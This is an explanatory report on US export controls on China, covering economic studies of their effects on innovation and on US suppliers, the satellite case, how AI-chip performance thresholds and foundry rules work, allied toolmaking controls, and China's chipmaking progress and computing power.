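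In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had promptly told the government. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were not publishing their methods. The statement did not mention a pause. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, released that summer, had openly described two other attacks, but neither affected any system in use.

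The companies defended the research itself, noting that "American labs are not the only research labs". They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, whose *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) had made the case at more length the day before. She welcomed coordination with security agencies and caution about disclosing a weakness before people could fix it. But she argued that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few AI laboratories, so slowing legitimate research would not stop an adversary from making them. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and the AI companies also have a commercial interest in continuing the research.

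The history of cryptography supports Goldwasser on whether such knowledge can be contained for good, but it is weaker evidence about a pause of a few months. The weaknesses are mathematical facts, and anyone with a good enough model might find them, but a foreign laboratory a year behind would probably learn of them later than one that stole the answer. A short delay could be valuable because the companies say newer encryption standards do not share the weaknesses, and OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027. But researchers who stop looking during a pause will not find the next weakness in time to warn anyone.

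The NSA has long relied on researchers' cooperation in this field. By 1982 it had a voluntary arrangement to read cryptography papers before publication and negotiate changes, which the Corson panel thought would be hard to copy in other subjects. Voluntary requests are easier now in one respect, because the work needs so much computing power that the agency can ask a handful of companies instead of a whole profession, but it cannot ask a laboratory in Beijing.

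## Do controls weaken the target's innovation or the controlling country's industry?

A Chinese company that can no longer buy an American component may fall behind, or it may develop a replacement. Its American supplier may have less to spend on research, or may find another customer. Economists have looked for these effects in company accounts, customs records and patents. There is fairly good evidence that controls reduce American suppliers' sales and lead some Chinese companies to patent more, but much less evidence on whether either country's technology gets better or worse as a result.

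### The 2007 rule on military use in China

In June 2007 BIS began requiring licences for certain dual-use goods if the exporter knew, or should have known, that they were for military use in China. Many American exporters could not work out how their Chinese customers were linked to the military, so they avoided any sale that might break the rule.

The way officials drew up the rule's list gives economists a comparison group. A draft from 2006 covered 77 categories of goods. After exporters commented, officials reviewed how useful each category was to the military, how much of it the United States exported and whether other countries sold it, and dropped 18. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese companies that had imported any of the 59 remaining categories before 2007 with companies that had imported only the dropped ones.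 Both groups were buying foreign goods that BIS had considered controlling, so they should resemble each other more than importers resemble Chinese companies in general.

Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares changes rather than levels. Suppose the companies affected by a control go from 10 patents a year to 18, while the comparison companies go from 6 to 9. The estimated effect of the control is:

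(18 − 10) − (9 − 6) = 5 patents a year

The estimate is right only if the affected companies and the comparison companies would have changed by the same amount without the export control. This is more believable because patenting and research spending in the two groups followed similar trends before 2007. The study also compares companies in the same county and year, so a local subsidy open to both groups would not distort the result.

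The affected companies' imports of controlled goods fell by 89.5 per cent from the United States and by 55.4 per cent from all countries, so other foreign suppliers replaced only part of the loss. The affected companies increased their research spending by 49.1 per cent, their patent applications by 41.3 per cent and their number of active inventors by 30.4 per cent. Privately owned companies accounted for most of the response. Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods also responded, increasing their patent applications in the controlled technologies by 361 per cent.

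These percentages are large partly because most of the companies did little research to begin with. The share of affected companies with any research spending rose by only 3.6 percentage points. For the suppliers, an increase of 361 per cent meant 0.07 more applications per company per year, so the starting level was:

0.07 ÷ 3.61 ≈ 0.02

or about one application per company every 50 years. Across all 1,321 affected suppliers, the increase comes to roughly 90 applications a year. The percentages are also less exact than they look. Among the importers, applications related to controlled goods rose by 65.1 per cent and all others by 41.6 per cent, yet the total rose by 41.3 per cent, which is less than either part. That is impossible for a simple count. It can happen here because the researchers estimated each figure separately, after transforming the data in a way that allows for companies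 with no patents.

### Why more patents need not mean equal capability

An invention must be new to be patented, but it need not work as well as the import it replaces. A company might patent several ways around a missing component and still end up with a more expensive or less reliable product. Liu and colleagues found that granted patents rose as well as applications, which makes it unlikely that the companies were just filing copies of foreign inventions. But relative to the comparison group, the affected companies' sales fell by 3.4 per cent and their capital by 5.7 per cent. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the extra research made the companies more productive.

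*Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* (Han, Jiang and Mei, 2026) measured how often Chinese and American patents cite each other. In fields where these citations were less common, Chinese companies produced more patents but had lower profits and productivity. They were apparently spending money to reinvent things they could once have bought or learned from.

The 2007 comparison has other weaknesses. When each affected company was compared with a closely matched one, the increase in research spending was no longer statistically significant, though the increase in patents was. Officials also did not choose the 18 dropped categories at random. Electrical machinery was the largest group among the controlled goods, while the dropped ones included many optical and surgical instruments. If Beijing was increasing its support for electronics in those years, some of the apparent effect of the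 control may have come from that policy. The supplier result is even less reliable because it relies on 2014 tax records to identify suppliers, and some of those companies may have become suppliers only because the rule created an opening for them.

### Chinese companies on the Entity List

Since 2018 the United States has relied heavily on the Entity List, which names companies rather than goods. Its effects are harder to measure because officials pick companies that are already large or strategically important, and it is difficult to find similar unlisted companies to compare them with.

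Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, found enough financial data to study 149 of the 1,227 Chinese entries on the list. After listing, the companies' revenue fell by 58 per cent and employment by 33 per cent compared with similar unlisted companies. Intangible assets, which include patents and licences, fell by 61 per cent. The companies' solvency did not change significantly, so listing seems to have shrunk them without threatening their survival. But the sample includes only companies with at least three years of accounts after listing, which leaves out any that closed quickly. The study also could not track whether listed companies moved business to new affiliates, so some of the lost revenue may have gone to those affiliates.

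Studies of patenting disagree. Han and colleagues found that listed companies and the companies downstream of them innovated less and made lower profits. Liu, Ruan and Zheng (2025), in a draft of *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* marked "very preliminary", found that listed companies filed more patents, especially for inventions. Both teams found gains upstream. Han and colleagues found higher productivity and more original research there, while Liu, Ruan and Zheng found that the listed companies' Chinese suppliers became more profitable.

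Han and colleagues define "upstream" by which technologies cite which, while Liu, Ruan and Zheng define it by who sells to whom. Both find the same pattern despite this difference, which is mildly reassuring. A listed company can shrink while its orders help another Chinese company grow, so the losses of listed companies overstate the loss to China as a whole.

### What American suppliers lost

The most detailed study of the cost to American companies is *Securing Technological Leadership?* by Crosignani, Han and colleagues at the Federal Reserve (2024). They identified the American suppliers of Chinese companies that BIS added to its lists between 2010 and 2022. In the weeks after their customers were listed, the share prices of 156 suppliers fell by 2.5 per cent more than the market would predict. The average loss was $857 million per supplier, or about $130 billion altogether. That total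 is a fall in market value over the whole period, not an annual loss of income.

Over the next three years the suppliers' revenue also fell by 8.6 per cent and their employment by 6.6 per cent, relative to similar exporters to China. They dropped some Chinese customers that were not on any list, probably because they feared future controls or illegal re-exports, and did not make up for the lost sales with new customers in the United States or friendly countries. The listed Chinese companies adjusted more easily. They replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones, and revenue rose at their existing suppliers outside the United States.

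In their analysis of company accounts, the researchers left out 17 suppliers whose share prices had not reacted most strongly to their customer's first listing. Leaving them out makes the estimated damage larger, or at least clearer, although the researchers report broadly similar results with those suppliers included. They did not measure research spending. Capital spending did not fall significantly, which suggests companies protected their long-term plans and cut staff instead.

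CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* looked at research spending in 30 large chip companies from the United States and allied countries. Andreas Schumacher classed each company as affected or unaffected, based on what its managers had told investors about the controls. In the two years after the United States added Huawei to its Entity List in 2019, research spending rose by about 30 per cent in both groups. After the October 2022 controls, it rose by 68 per cent in the affected companies and 27 per cent in the others.

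The 2022 controls covered the chips and equipment needed for AI data centres at a time when demand for those products was booming. Schumacher names this demand as one possible explanation for the rise in the restricted companies' research spending, along with government subsidies and the companies' strong market positions. Spending might have risen even faster without the controls, so the rise is weak evidence that export controls stimulate research. The sample also came from a stock index as it stood in September 2024, so it favours companies that were doing well by then.

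The two studies are compatible. Crosignani and colleagues cover many industries and measure mainly sales, jobs and share prices, whereas Schumacher covers one industry during an extraordinary boom and measures research. A company can lose Chinese sales and still spend more on research if demand from other customers is strong enough. However, Liu, Ruan and Zheng found that the American suppliers' patents became less valuable and drew fewer citations, so research spending may also be an incomplete measure of the effect on innovation.

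Evidence from another market suggests that the damage can spread beyond the restricted product. *CTRL+EXP+DEL* (Basker and Kamal, 2026) used Census Bureau records to study American controls on exports to Russia in 2014. Affected companies exported less of other products and less to other countries, and their average payroll fell. Basker and Kamal calculate that the share of American exports under control doubled between 2010 and 2024, so more companies now face these costs.

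### The commercial satellite case

Satellite controls are the standard example of export controls that hurt the industry they were supposed to protect. From 1976 the United States generally treated commercial satellites as munitions, and in 1996 it moved them to the Commerce Department's looser rules. That year a Chinese rocket failed while carrying a satellite built by the American company Loral. Engineers from Loral and Hughes, another American company, helped review the failure without a licence to discuss the rocket. The government suspected that their advice could also improve Chinese missiles, and both companies paid heavy fines. In 1998 Congress ordered satellites back onto the munitions list, and the change took effect in March 1999.

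Under ITAR, a single controlled American part made a foreign satellite subject to American control. According to *ITAR Reform a Work in Progress*, a briefing by the law firm Milbank, this led the European manufacturer Thales Alenia Space to develop an "ITAR-free" satellite with no American parts. *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (Hoffner 2020) traces the idea to the French company Alcatel Space, which began advertising such satellites in 2002. Their main attraction was that buyers could launch them on China's cheap Long March rockets. American competitors complained in Satellite Today's *ITAR* (2008) that they could not offer the same. The Space Review, an online magazine, reported that no Chinese operator had bought a satellite subject to American control since the change.

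Sources agree that the American share of the market fell after 1999, but their figures vary widely. The figures below include one from Freethink's *Why the U.S. government treated satellites and machine guns as the same*, which counts orders, and one from a 2007 study led by the Air Force Research Laboratory.

| Source of the estimate | American share before | American share after |
|---|---|---|
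| Merton | 73% in 1995 | 25% in 2005 |
| Air Force study | 63% in 1996–98 | 41% in 2002–05 |
| The Space Review | 83% on average before 1999 | 50% |
| Freethink | About 80% in the late 1990s | About 50% in 2000, and no higher in the following years |

Hoffner thinks the controls get too much of the blame. By 2013 the American share had reached 69 per cent, higher than in 1996–98, although satellites were still on the munitions list. The industry records revenue when a satellite is launched, usually at least three years after the order, so much of the revenue from 1996–98 came from satellites ordered while the earlier munitions controls were in force. The telecommunications crash of the early 2000s also bankrupted several American space companies.

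However, according to Freethink, the American share of orders fell as soon as the rules changed and stayed at about 50 per cent or lower in the following years. The delay between order and launch does not explain this. The crash may explain part of it if American makers' customers suffered most. But Chinese operators refused to buy controlled satellites, which is direct evidence that American companies lost some business because of the rules.

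In the Air Force study, 202 companies reported losing $2.35 billion of foreign sales to the controls between 2003 and 2006, or about $590 million a year. This was 17 per cent of American space companies' foreign sales, but only about 1 per cent of their total revenue. A Commerce Department survey put the losses for 2009–12 at $988 million to $2 billion. The respondents had an interest in looser rules, as did the companies that estimated their losses from the cryptography controls. The Commerce survey found little sign of research moving abroad. The controls had led 116 companies to change their research spending, but only 23, or 1.9 per cent, had moved production or research facilities out of the United States.

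Thales had dropped its ITAR-free satellites by 2013, and the State Department discovered that the best-selling model had contained controlled American parts all along. Suppliers including Aeroflex, of New York, had failed to get licences for those parts. Avoiding controlled parts was evidently hard even for a company that had made their absence a selling point.

In their *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012), the Departments of Defense and State concluded that treating ordinary communications satellites as munitions brought "no noticeable benefit to national security", because other countries sold equivalent ones. The US government also lost information, because buyers who avoided American parts no longer had to tell American officials what they were building. The departments still wanted some controls, because even ordinary satellites could give a country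 with little experience in space its first military communications or imaging.

Congress let the President move most commercial satellites back to the Commerce list, and the change took effect in November 2014. But Congress kept the ban on sales to China, which also covered foreign satellites with any American content. The reform made business with allies easier but did not reopen the Chinese market, which had made ITAR-free satellites attractive. Hoffner argues that keeping the ban made the reform politically possible, at a time when defence cuts had left the industry more dependent on commercial customers.

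### Lost revenue against protected demand

Lost revenue is most worrying in industries with high fixed costs. Designing a new chip costs about the same whether a company sells a thousand or a million, so every lost customer leaves less money for the next design. ITIF's *Export Controls Shrink Global Markets US Semiconductors Need to Survive* (2023) adds that when those sales go to Chinese companies, the revenue helps them grow, cut prices and pay for their own research. ITIF is a Washington think tank that wants to keep chip controls to a minimum. Lost revenue can also affect the armed forces. Meijer (2011), in *Controlling the Uncontrollable?*, explains that commercial research has increasingly outpaced government-funded research since the 1980s, so modern militaries depend on technology that ordinary customers pay for.

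Long (2025), in *Decoupling Risks*, estimated for ITIF what would happen if the American chip industry lost the Chinese market completely. American companies would lose about $77 billion of sales in the first year. Companies in South Korea, the European Union, Taiwan and Japan would gain $62 billion between them, and Chinese companies only $9 billion. The real controls are much narrower than this, but the estimate shows where the money might go. If every company spent a fifth of its revenue on research, the effect on yearly research budgets would be:

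- American companies: $77 billion × 0.2 = $15.4 billion less
- companies in the four allied economies: $62 billion × 0.2 = $12.4 billion more
- Chinese companies: $9 billion × 0.2 = $1.8 billion more.

On these assumptions, a control that the United States imposes alone mostly moves research to its allies, and China can still buy most of what it wants. There is some evidence of this. Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), in *Throwing sand in the chips*, found that American controls reduced American chip exports to China, while exports of chipmaking equipment from the European Union, Japan and Singapore rose.

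Allied cooperation closes that gap, but it also leaves more of the market to Chinese suppliers. If the allies stopped selling too, and Chinese companies could supply half of the $62 billion, their extra research money would rise from $1.8 billion to $8 billion. If they could supply none of it, that money would stay at $1.8 billion and Chinese customers would go without. The closer the target's own companies are to making a usable substitute, therefore, the less a joint control damages the target and the more likely it is to create a competitor.

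Domestic industries have grown before when buyers lost access to foreign suppliers. Liu and colleagues cite research showing that a trade blockade during the Napoleonic Wars led French manufacturers to adopt mechanised cotton spinning, with lasting effects on French industry. They also cite a study of China's 2010 cuts in rare-earth exports, which encouraged new supplies and innovation in other countries. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* describes Chinese chip-equipment makers gaining market share. Besides bringing in money, these sales put the machines in working factories, where the makers learn what is wrong with them, which they would not learn from government subsidies alone.

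Protected demand does little, however, for a local supplier that cannot get the machines or skills it needs. It also hurts buyers, who must use worse products in the meantime. That may be why Han and colleagues found gains upstream and losses among the listed companies and their customers. Chinese suppliers also need to expect the control to last, because if Washington lifts it in a trade deal, a new factory could lose its customers before it has paid for itself. The threat of another control, though, gives those customers a reason to keep a Chinese supplier.

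Lost revenue hurts the controlling country's industry most when the target is a large customer, other buyers are scarce and foreign competitors are ready to take over. Satellite makers faced all three conditions in the early 2000s, at least for a few years. For makers of AI chips after 2022, by contrast, other buyers were not scarce, and they had more orders elsewhere than they could easily fill. When demand is that strong, refusing a Chinese order mainly changes who gets the chip, and the maker loses little research money until demand slackens.

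Early figures can overstate or understate the effects of controls. Sales by the three largest American makers of chipmaking equipment grew faster in China than in the rest of the world every year from 2016 to 2024, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Researcher Export Controls Should Make China Tech Goals as Expensive and Complicated* (2024). Chinese companies were probably stocking up before the next round of controls. The threat of controls therefore raised the American companies' revenue at first, but losses may follow once Chinese buyers have full stocks and Chinese equipment has improved.

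American companies would probably have lost some of their Chinese sales even without tighter controls, because Beijing was already trying to replace foreign chips before the controls tightened. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that the fairly open trade before 2018 earned American companies revenue but also helped China develop some competitive capabilities.

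## Why is computing hardware easier to control than code?

An export control is less likely to create a foreign competitor when the product is very hard to make. In 1997 about 80 volunteers rebuilt the encryption program PGP from printed books using ordinary computers. An AI chip passes through factories in several countries, and only one or two companies in the world can carry out some of the steps. The United States can therefore restrict chips at those steps, which had no equivalent for encryption software. But many of those companies are foreign, so the United States needs other governments' help.

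### From design to server

Companies such as Nvidia design most AI chips but do not manufacture them. They send their designs to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. The foundry coats a silicon disc (a wafer) with light-sensitive material, and a lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto it. Other machines etch the pattern, add thin films and measure the result. The foundry repeats these steps for dozens of layers, which takes months.

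Lithography largely determines how small a chip's circuits can be. Making the most advanced chips requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The best of these, called immersion machines, print finer patterns by using a layer of water between the lens and the wafer.

The processor also needs fast memory. Memory companies stack DRAM chips to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and a packaging plant mounts the stacks beside the processor so that data travels only millimetres. Finally, an assembler builds the packaged chips into servers, often eight to a server, with power supplies, cooling and network links.

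| Step | Leading company | Home | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia | United States | 80% or more of AI-chip sales |
| Lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands | All EUV machines, 98.7% of immersion machines |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan | 70% of foundry revenue |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix | South Korea | More than half |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | Most AI chips |
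| Server assembly | Foxconn | Taiwan | 40% of AI servers |

ASML's share of immersion machines is an estimate from *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). The other percentages are rough industry figures for 2025, and Foxconn's share is the company's own figure.

Market share alone is a poor guide to where a control will work, because it doesn't show whether buyers can go elsewhere. Customers cut off from Foxconn can use several other assemblers, and those cut off from SK Hynix can try to buy memory from Samsung or the American company Micron. But ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines, so a foundry it cannot supply has no alternative. ASML makes the light sources for these machines in California, which has helped the US government influence where the Dutch company sells.

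### Chips compared with programs

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists three properties that make computing power easier to regulate than data or algorithms. Outsiders can detect it, sellers can refuse to supply it, and officials can measure it. For example, 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw up to 7 megawatts, excluding cooling, so a large data centre is hard to hide. The owner of an H100 also cannot copy it as they could copy code.

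A single chip is much easier to hide than a data centre. Ansari points out that the controls work only if officials can check who is using a chip after its sale and notice when it goes to the wrong country, but the rules give them no technical means of doing either.

Chips also go out of date quickly. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that the speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips on 16-bit numbers, which are common in AI work, doubled every 1.43 years. Over four years, that makes new chips faster by a factor of:

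2^(4 ÷ 1.43) ≈ 7

A country that smuggles in one batch of chips must smuggle in more to keep up, whereas a copy of the encryption program PGP could protect messages for many years.

The table compares encryption software and chips with three other things governments have tried to control. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model.

| | Cost of another copy | Suppliers | Visibility | How fast it goes out of date |
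|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption software | Almost nothing | Hundreds | Very low | Slowly |
| AI chips | Thousands of dollars | A few designers, one main foundry | Low for one chip, high for a data centre | Within a few years |
| Chipmaking tools | Millions of dollars, and far more for EUV | One to five for most types | High | Slowly, if serviced |
| Know-how | Months or years of teaching | Experienced staff at a few companies | Very low | Within a few years |
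| Model weights | Almost nothing | A few for the best models, more for others | Very low | Within months |

Chipmaking tools are the easiest to control in most respects. A lithography machine is too large to hide in luggage, and the maker usually knows where it is because its engineers service it. But a control on new sales does not affect the machines a country already owns, which can run for decades. Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them, as with encryption software. Woodward and Rogoyski consider the leading AI models hard to control with conventional export law, although the United States and China have about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run them.

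### How the rules measure a chip

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted chips that had both high processing performance and a link to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which were almost the same as its restricted A100 and H100 but had slower links. The Chinese AI developer DeepSeek reportedly used a few thousand H800s. A year later BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the condition on link speed, which brought the A800 and H800 under control.

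The main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

Chips usually multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total in one step, and the rule counts that step as two operations. Nvidia's published speeds for 16-bit numbers are about 989 trillion operations a second for the H100 and 148 trillion for the H20, which it designed for China. This gives:

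- H100: 989 × 16 = 15,824
- H20: 148 × 16 = 2,368

Nvidia also advertises twice that speed for the H100, but the chip reaches it only when half the numbers in a calculation are zero, and the rule does not count the higher speed. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers doubles the speed but halves the bit length, so the TPP stays about the same.

BIS also divides TPP by the chip's area in square millimetres to get the chip's performance density. Without this second test, a company could split a powerful processor into several small ones, each below the TPP limit, and let customers connect them. The H100 and H20 both have an area of about 814 square millimetres, so their densities are 19.4 and 2.9 respectively.

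| Tier | Chips covered | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | TPP of at least 4,800, or TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92 | Covered | Not covered |
| Lower | TPP from 2,400 to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 to 5.92, or TPP of at least 1,600 with a density from 3.2 to 5.92 | In the upper tier | Not covered |

The H20 missed the lower tier by 32 points of TPP. But TPP doesn't measure memory speed, which often matters more than calculating speed when a model is answering users' questions. The H20's memory is faster than the H100's. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, although the chip did not meet the full conditions of either tier.

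Like the old 40-bit limit on encryption keys, these thresholds stay fixed while the technology improves. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated that Nvidia's best chip in 2025, the B300, had 23.6 times the TPP of the H20. In December 2025 the United States agreed to let approved customers buy the H200, which has about the same TPP as the H100 but more memory. This reduced the ratio to 3.54. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then provided for case-by-case review of licence applications for chips of this class. The ratios compare single chips, so a buyer can partly close the gap by using more of them, but this requires more electricity and more complicated connections.

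According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the H200 is only marginally more powerful than Huawei's Ascend 910C, so the TPP thresholds are well below what Chinese companies can design. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, argue that SMIC's limited production is a more immediate constraint on these companies than design.

### What foundries must presume

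A Chinese company can also send its design to a foundry abroad and understate what the chip can do. The foundry receives patterns to print, so it has no working chip to test before production. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* explains that foundries struggled to detect false performance claims. In 2024 the analysis firm TechInsights found silicon made by TSMC in a Huawei AI processor. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese customer whose chip matched the one in the Huawei processor, though Sophgo denied dealing with Huawei.

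The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) reversed the burden of proof. Foundries and packaging companies had to presume that any logic chip of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or newer was a controlled data-centre chip. They could overcome the presumption in three main ways:

- BIS had approved the chip's designer, or the designer qualified for temporary authorisation
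- the foundry packaged the chip itself, outside China and other restricted countries, and confirmed that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors
- a packaging company approved by BIS confirmed the transistor count.

A foundry can estimate the number of transistors from the chip's area and the manufacturing process, without trusting the customer. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, or about 98 million per square millimetre. At that density, a chip reaches the limit at an area of:

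30 billion ÷ 98 million ≈ 306 square millimetres

This is less than two-fifths of the H100's area. Most phone processors fall below the limit, so their makers could still use foreign foundries.

Foundries also had to investigate designers with temporary authorisation and report on them to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025). In April 2026, BIS gave designers until the end of the year to apply for approval (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

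In November 2026 BIS narrowed the ways to overcome the presumption for chips from designers that were neither approved nor authorised. Morrison Foerster explains that the change depends on where the designer is located or its ultimate parent is headquartered. A Chinese group will therefore find it harder to get its chips made through a design company in another country.

### Why allied governments matter

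Controls on chipmaking tools limit the chips a country can make in future. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, and in 2023 the Dutch government also began restricting exports of some of the company's immersion machines. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment the same year. But the United States, Japan and the Netherlands each run their own controls, as TrendForce (2026) notes, so one country may allow sales of older machines or repairs that another forbids.

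According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, the Trump administration had not substantially changed these controls since December 2024, so members of Congress drafted their own. The bill, introduced in April 2026, would have the US government press allies to match American restrictions on sales and servicing. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' draft *MATCH Act* (2026), allies would have to refuse licences for supplying or servicing equipment at named Chinese facilities. If they had not adopted comparable controls within 150 days, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment.

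Allies and American technology companies objected, and Congress removed some of the restrictions. Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* reported that the revised bill still restricted sales of ASML's immersion machines to all of China. By late November its supporters had attached it to the annual defence bill, which made it more likely to pass. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament, "The Netherlands will not have its policies dictated to it," according to Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026). He was also seeking support from other European governments. The dispute resembles the one over the Siberian pipeline in 1982. But ASML depends on American parts far more than Dresser France claimed to, so the Dutch government would have more trouble protecting the company.

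ASML has much to lose from the bill. China accounted for 41 per cent of its system sales in 2024 and 33 per cent in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. By mid-2026 the share had fallen to 20 per cent, yet ASML raised its forecast for total sales that year to between €43 billion and €45 billion. Strong demand elsewhere is making the loss of Chinese orders easier to bear for now. The American toolmaker Applied Materials expects to lose $600 million to $710 million of Chinese revenue in its current fiscal year.

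### Building around the hub

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described the power and the risk of such controls in a 2019 article, *Weaponized Interdependence*. When much of the world's trade, finance or data passes through a few hubs, the states with legal authority over them can watch what rivals are doing or cut them off. But each use of that power gives other countries a reason to find a way around the hub.

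ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, made a similar argument in October 2026, saying that limits on sales would push Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Dassen had an interest in selling more machines, but Chinese purchasing has moved in the direction he described. Chinese factories bought about 10 per cent of their equipment from domestic makers in 2022 and 35 per cent in 2025, according to industry figures in Tom's Hardware. Since the end of 2025, Beijing has required them to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from domestic makers. Because of that requirement, Chinese toolmakers would keep getting orders even if the United States and its allies relaxed their controls.

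Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the controls can preserve the American lead for long. They cite Britain's failure to keep its textile machinery from spreading during the Industrial Revolution. A modern chip factory is probably harder to copy than that comparison suggests. A few skilled emigrants could rebuild a spinning machine from memory, whereas ASML, which makes the lithography machines used in chip factories, depends on thousands of suppliers. But China has far more money and engineers than the early American textile industry did, so the added difficulty may only delay China for longer.

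### Where Chinese chipmaking stands

China's progress in making chip equipment is uneven. By 2025 Chinese companies supplied more than 40 per cent of the country's new equipment for etching and for depositing thin films, but only 18 per cent of its lithography equipment, most of it for older chips and packaging. Naura, a Beijing company that makes etching and deposition machines, became the world's fifth-largest chip-equipment maker by sales.

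In July 2026 Reuters identified Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company, as the maker of China's first production immersion machines. Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* called this mass production, but the plan was for about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML delivers roughly 130 a year. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had delivered the first five and that chip factories were beginning to test them. Aishengna has not published the machines' speed or accuracy. The Financial Times compared an earlier prototype from one of the teams Aishengna absorbed with a machine ASML introduced in 2008.

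China's new Chinese-made lithography machines are supposed to print 28-nanometre features in one exposure and 7-nanometre chips with several. Many of their critical components come from Japan, and late deliveries have limited production. Wider Japanese export controls could therefore slow production of these machines too.

Another Shanghai company, SMEE, made a more confident claim in November, saying that more than 90 per cent of the key components in its machines for printing circuits on wafers were domestic, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). But as of August, the most advanced machine it was shipping was for 90-nanometre chips, so the claim may apply mainly to simpler machines. The remaining components could also include those hardest to make.

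China is further from making its own EUV machines. In October the Chinese start-up Langdao Silex showed a prototype light source that produced 15 watts (Li, 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*). ASML's production machines have about 600 watts, 40 times as much, and a group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100. Langdao Silex expects to sell its source within three to five years, but a light source is only one part of an EUV machine. Some experts doubt that China will have a viable machine within a decade (Jo, 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*). One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University in Seoul, suggested that such announcements might be partly meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless.

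SMIC still makes its best chips with an improved version of its 7-nanometre process. Lee (2026) reported in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* that a Huawei phone processor made this way was much less efficient than foreign rivals. SMIC is China's only foundry at this level, and it used 93.7 per cent of its total capacity in the second quarter of 2026, according to James (2026) in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. The controls have left Chinese chip designers with few other foundries to use, which has helped SMIC raise its prices.

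*Китайская SMIC почти догнала Samsung* (MPAK, 2026) reported that SMIC's foundry revenue was close to Samsung's by September, though TSMC was far ahead of both. Revenue is a poor measure of how advanced a foundry is, because older chips bring in a lot of money. *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one* (Hsiao, 2026) concluded that Chinese foundries had proved they could fill their factories and make money on older chips, but had not closed the gap in lithography, high-end measuring equipment or the most advanced chips.

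Chinese companies make HBM2, an eight-year-old type of memory that the United States generally still allows them to buy. They had announced plans to ship HBM3, which is two versions newer, by 2026. Nvidia's H100 chip used HBM3 in 2022, and the company has since moved to faster versions.

All of China's advanced chips still come from factories that use ASML machines, according to Tom's Hardware. Chinese factories have prepared for a ban on servicing them by hiring outside engineers and buying spare parts on the grey market. Such a ban would probably hurt the factories sooner than further limits on new machines, but would also give them a reason to accept a slower Chinese machine that they could get repaired.

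## How much computing power has China obtained under the controls?

China makes few advanced AI chips, so its companies have relied heavily on foreign ones, which they bought under American rules or obtained in spite of them. By the end of 2025 China probably had the computing power of 1.5 million to 2.8 million Nvidia H100s, and smuggled chips may have provided about a third of it. The United States had roughly six to eleven times as much computing power as China. Analysts count in H100s because chips differ so much in speed. A chip that does twice as many operations a second as an H100 counts as two.

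### Chips the United States allowed

Until October 2023 Chinese companies could lawfully buy the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed to stay within the first American limits. The much slower H20 replaced them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), from a research group that tracks the AI industry, puts China's H20 imports at almost $18 billion before the United States began requiring a licence for them in April 2025. Together these chips were only as fast as about 220,000 H100s, so Chinese buyers paid roughly:

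$18 billion ÷ 220,000 ≈ $82,000 per H100-equivalent

In the smuggling cases that Epoch lists, the manufacturer's price of an H100 was about $25,000. Comparing the H20 with the H100 by the price of computing power slightly understates the H20's value because it ignores that chip's fast memory. For training new models, though, the control made lawful computing power about three times as expensive.

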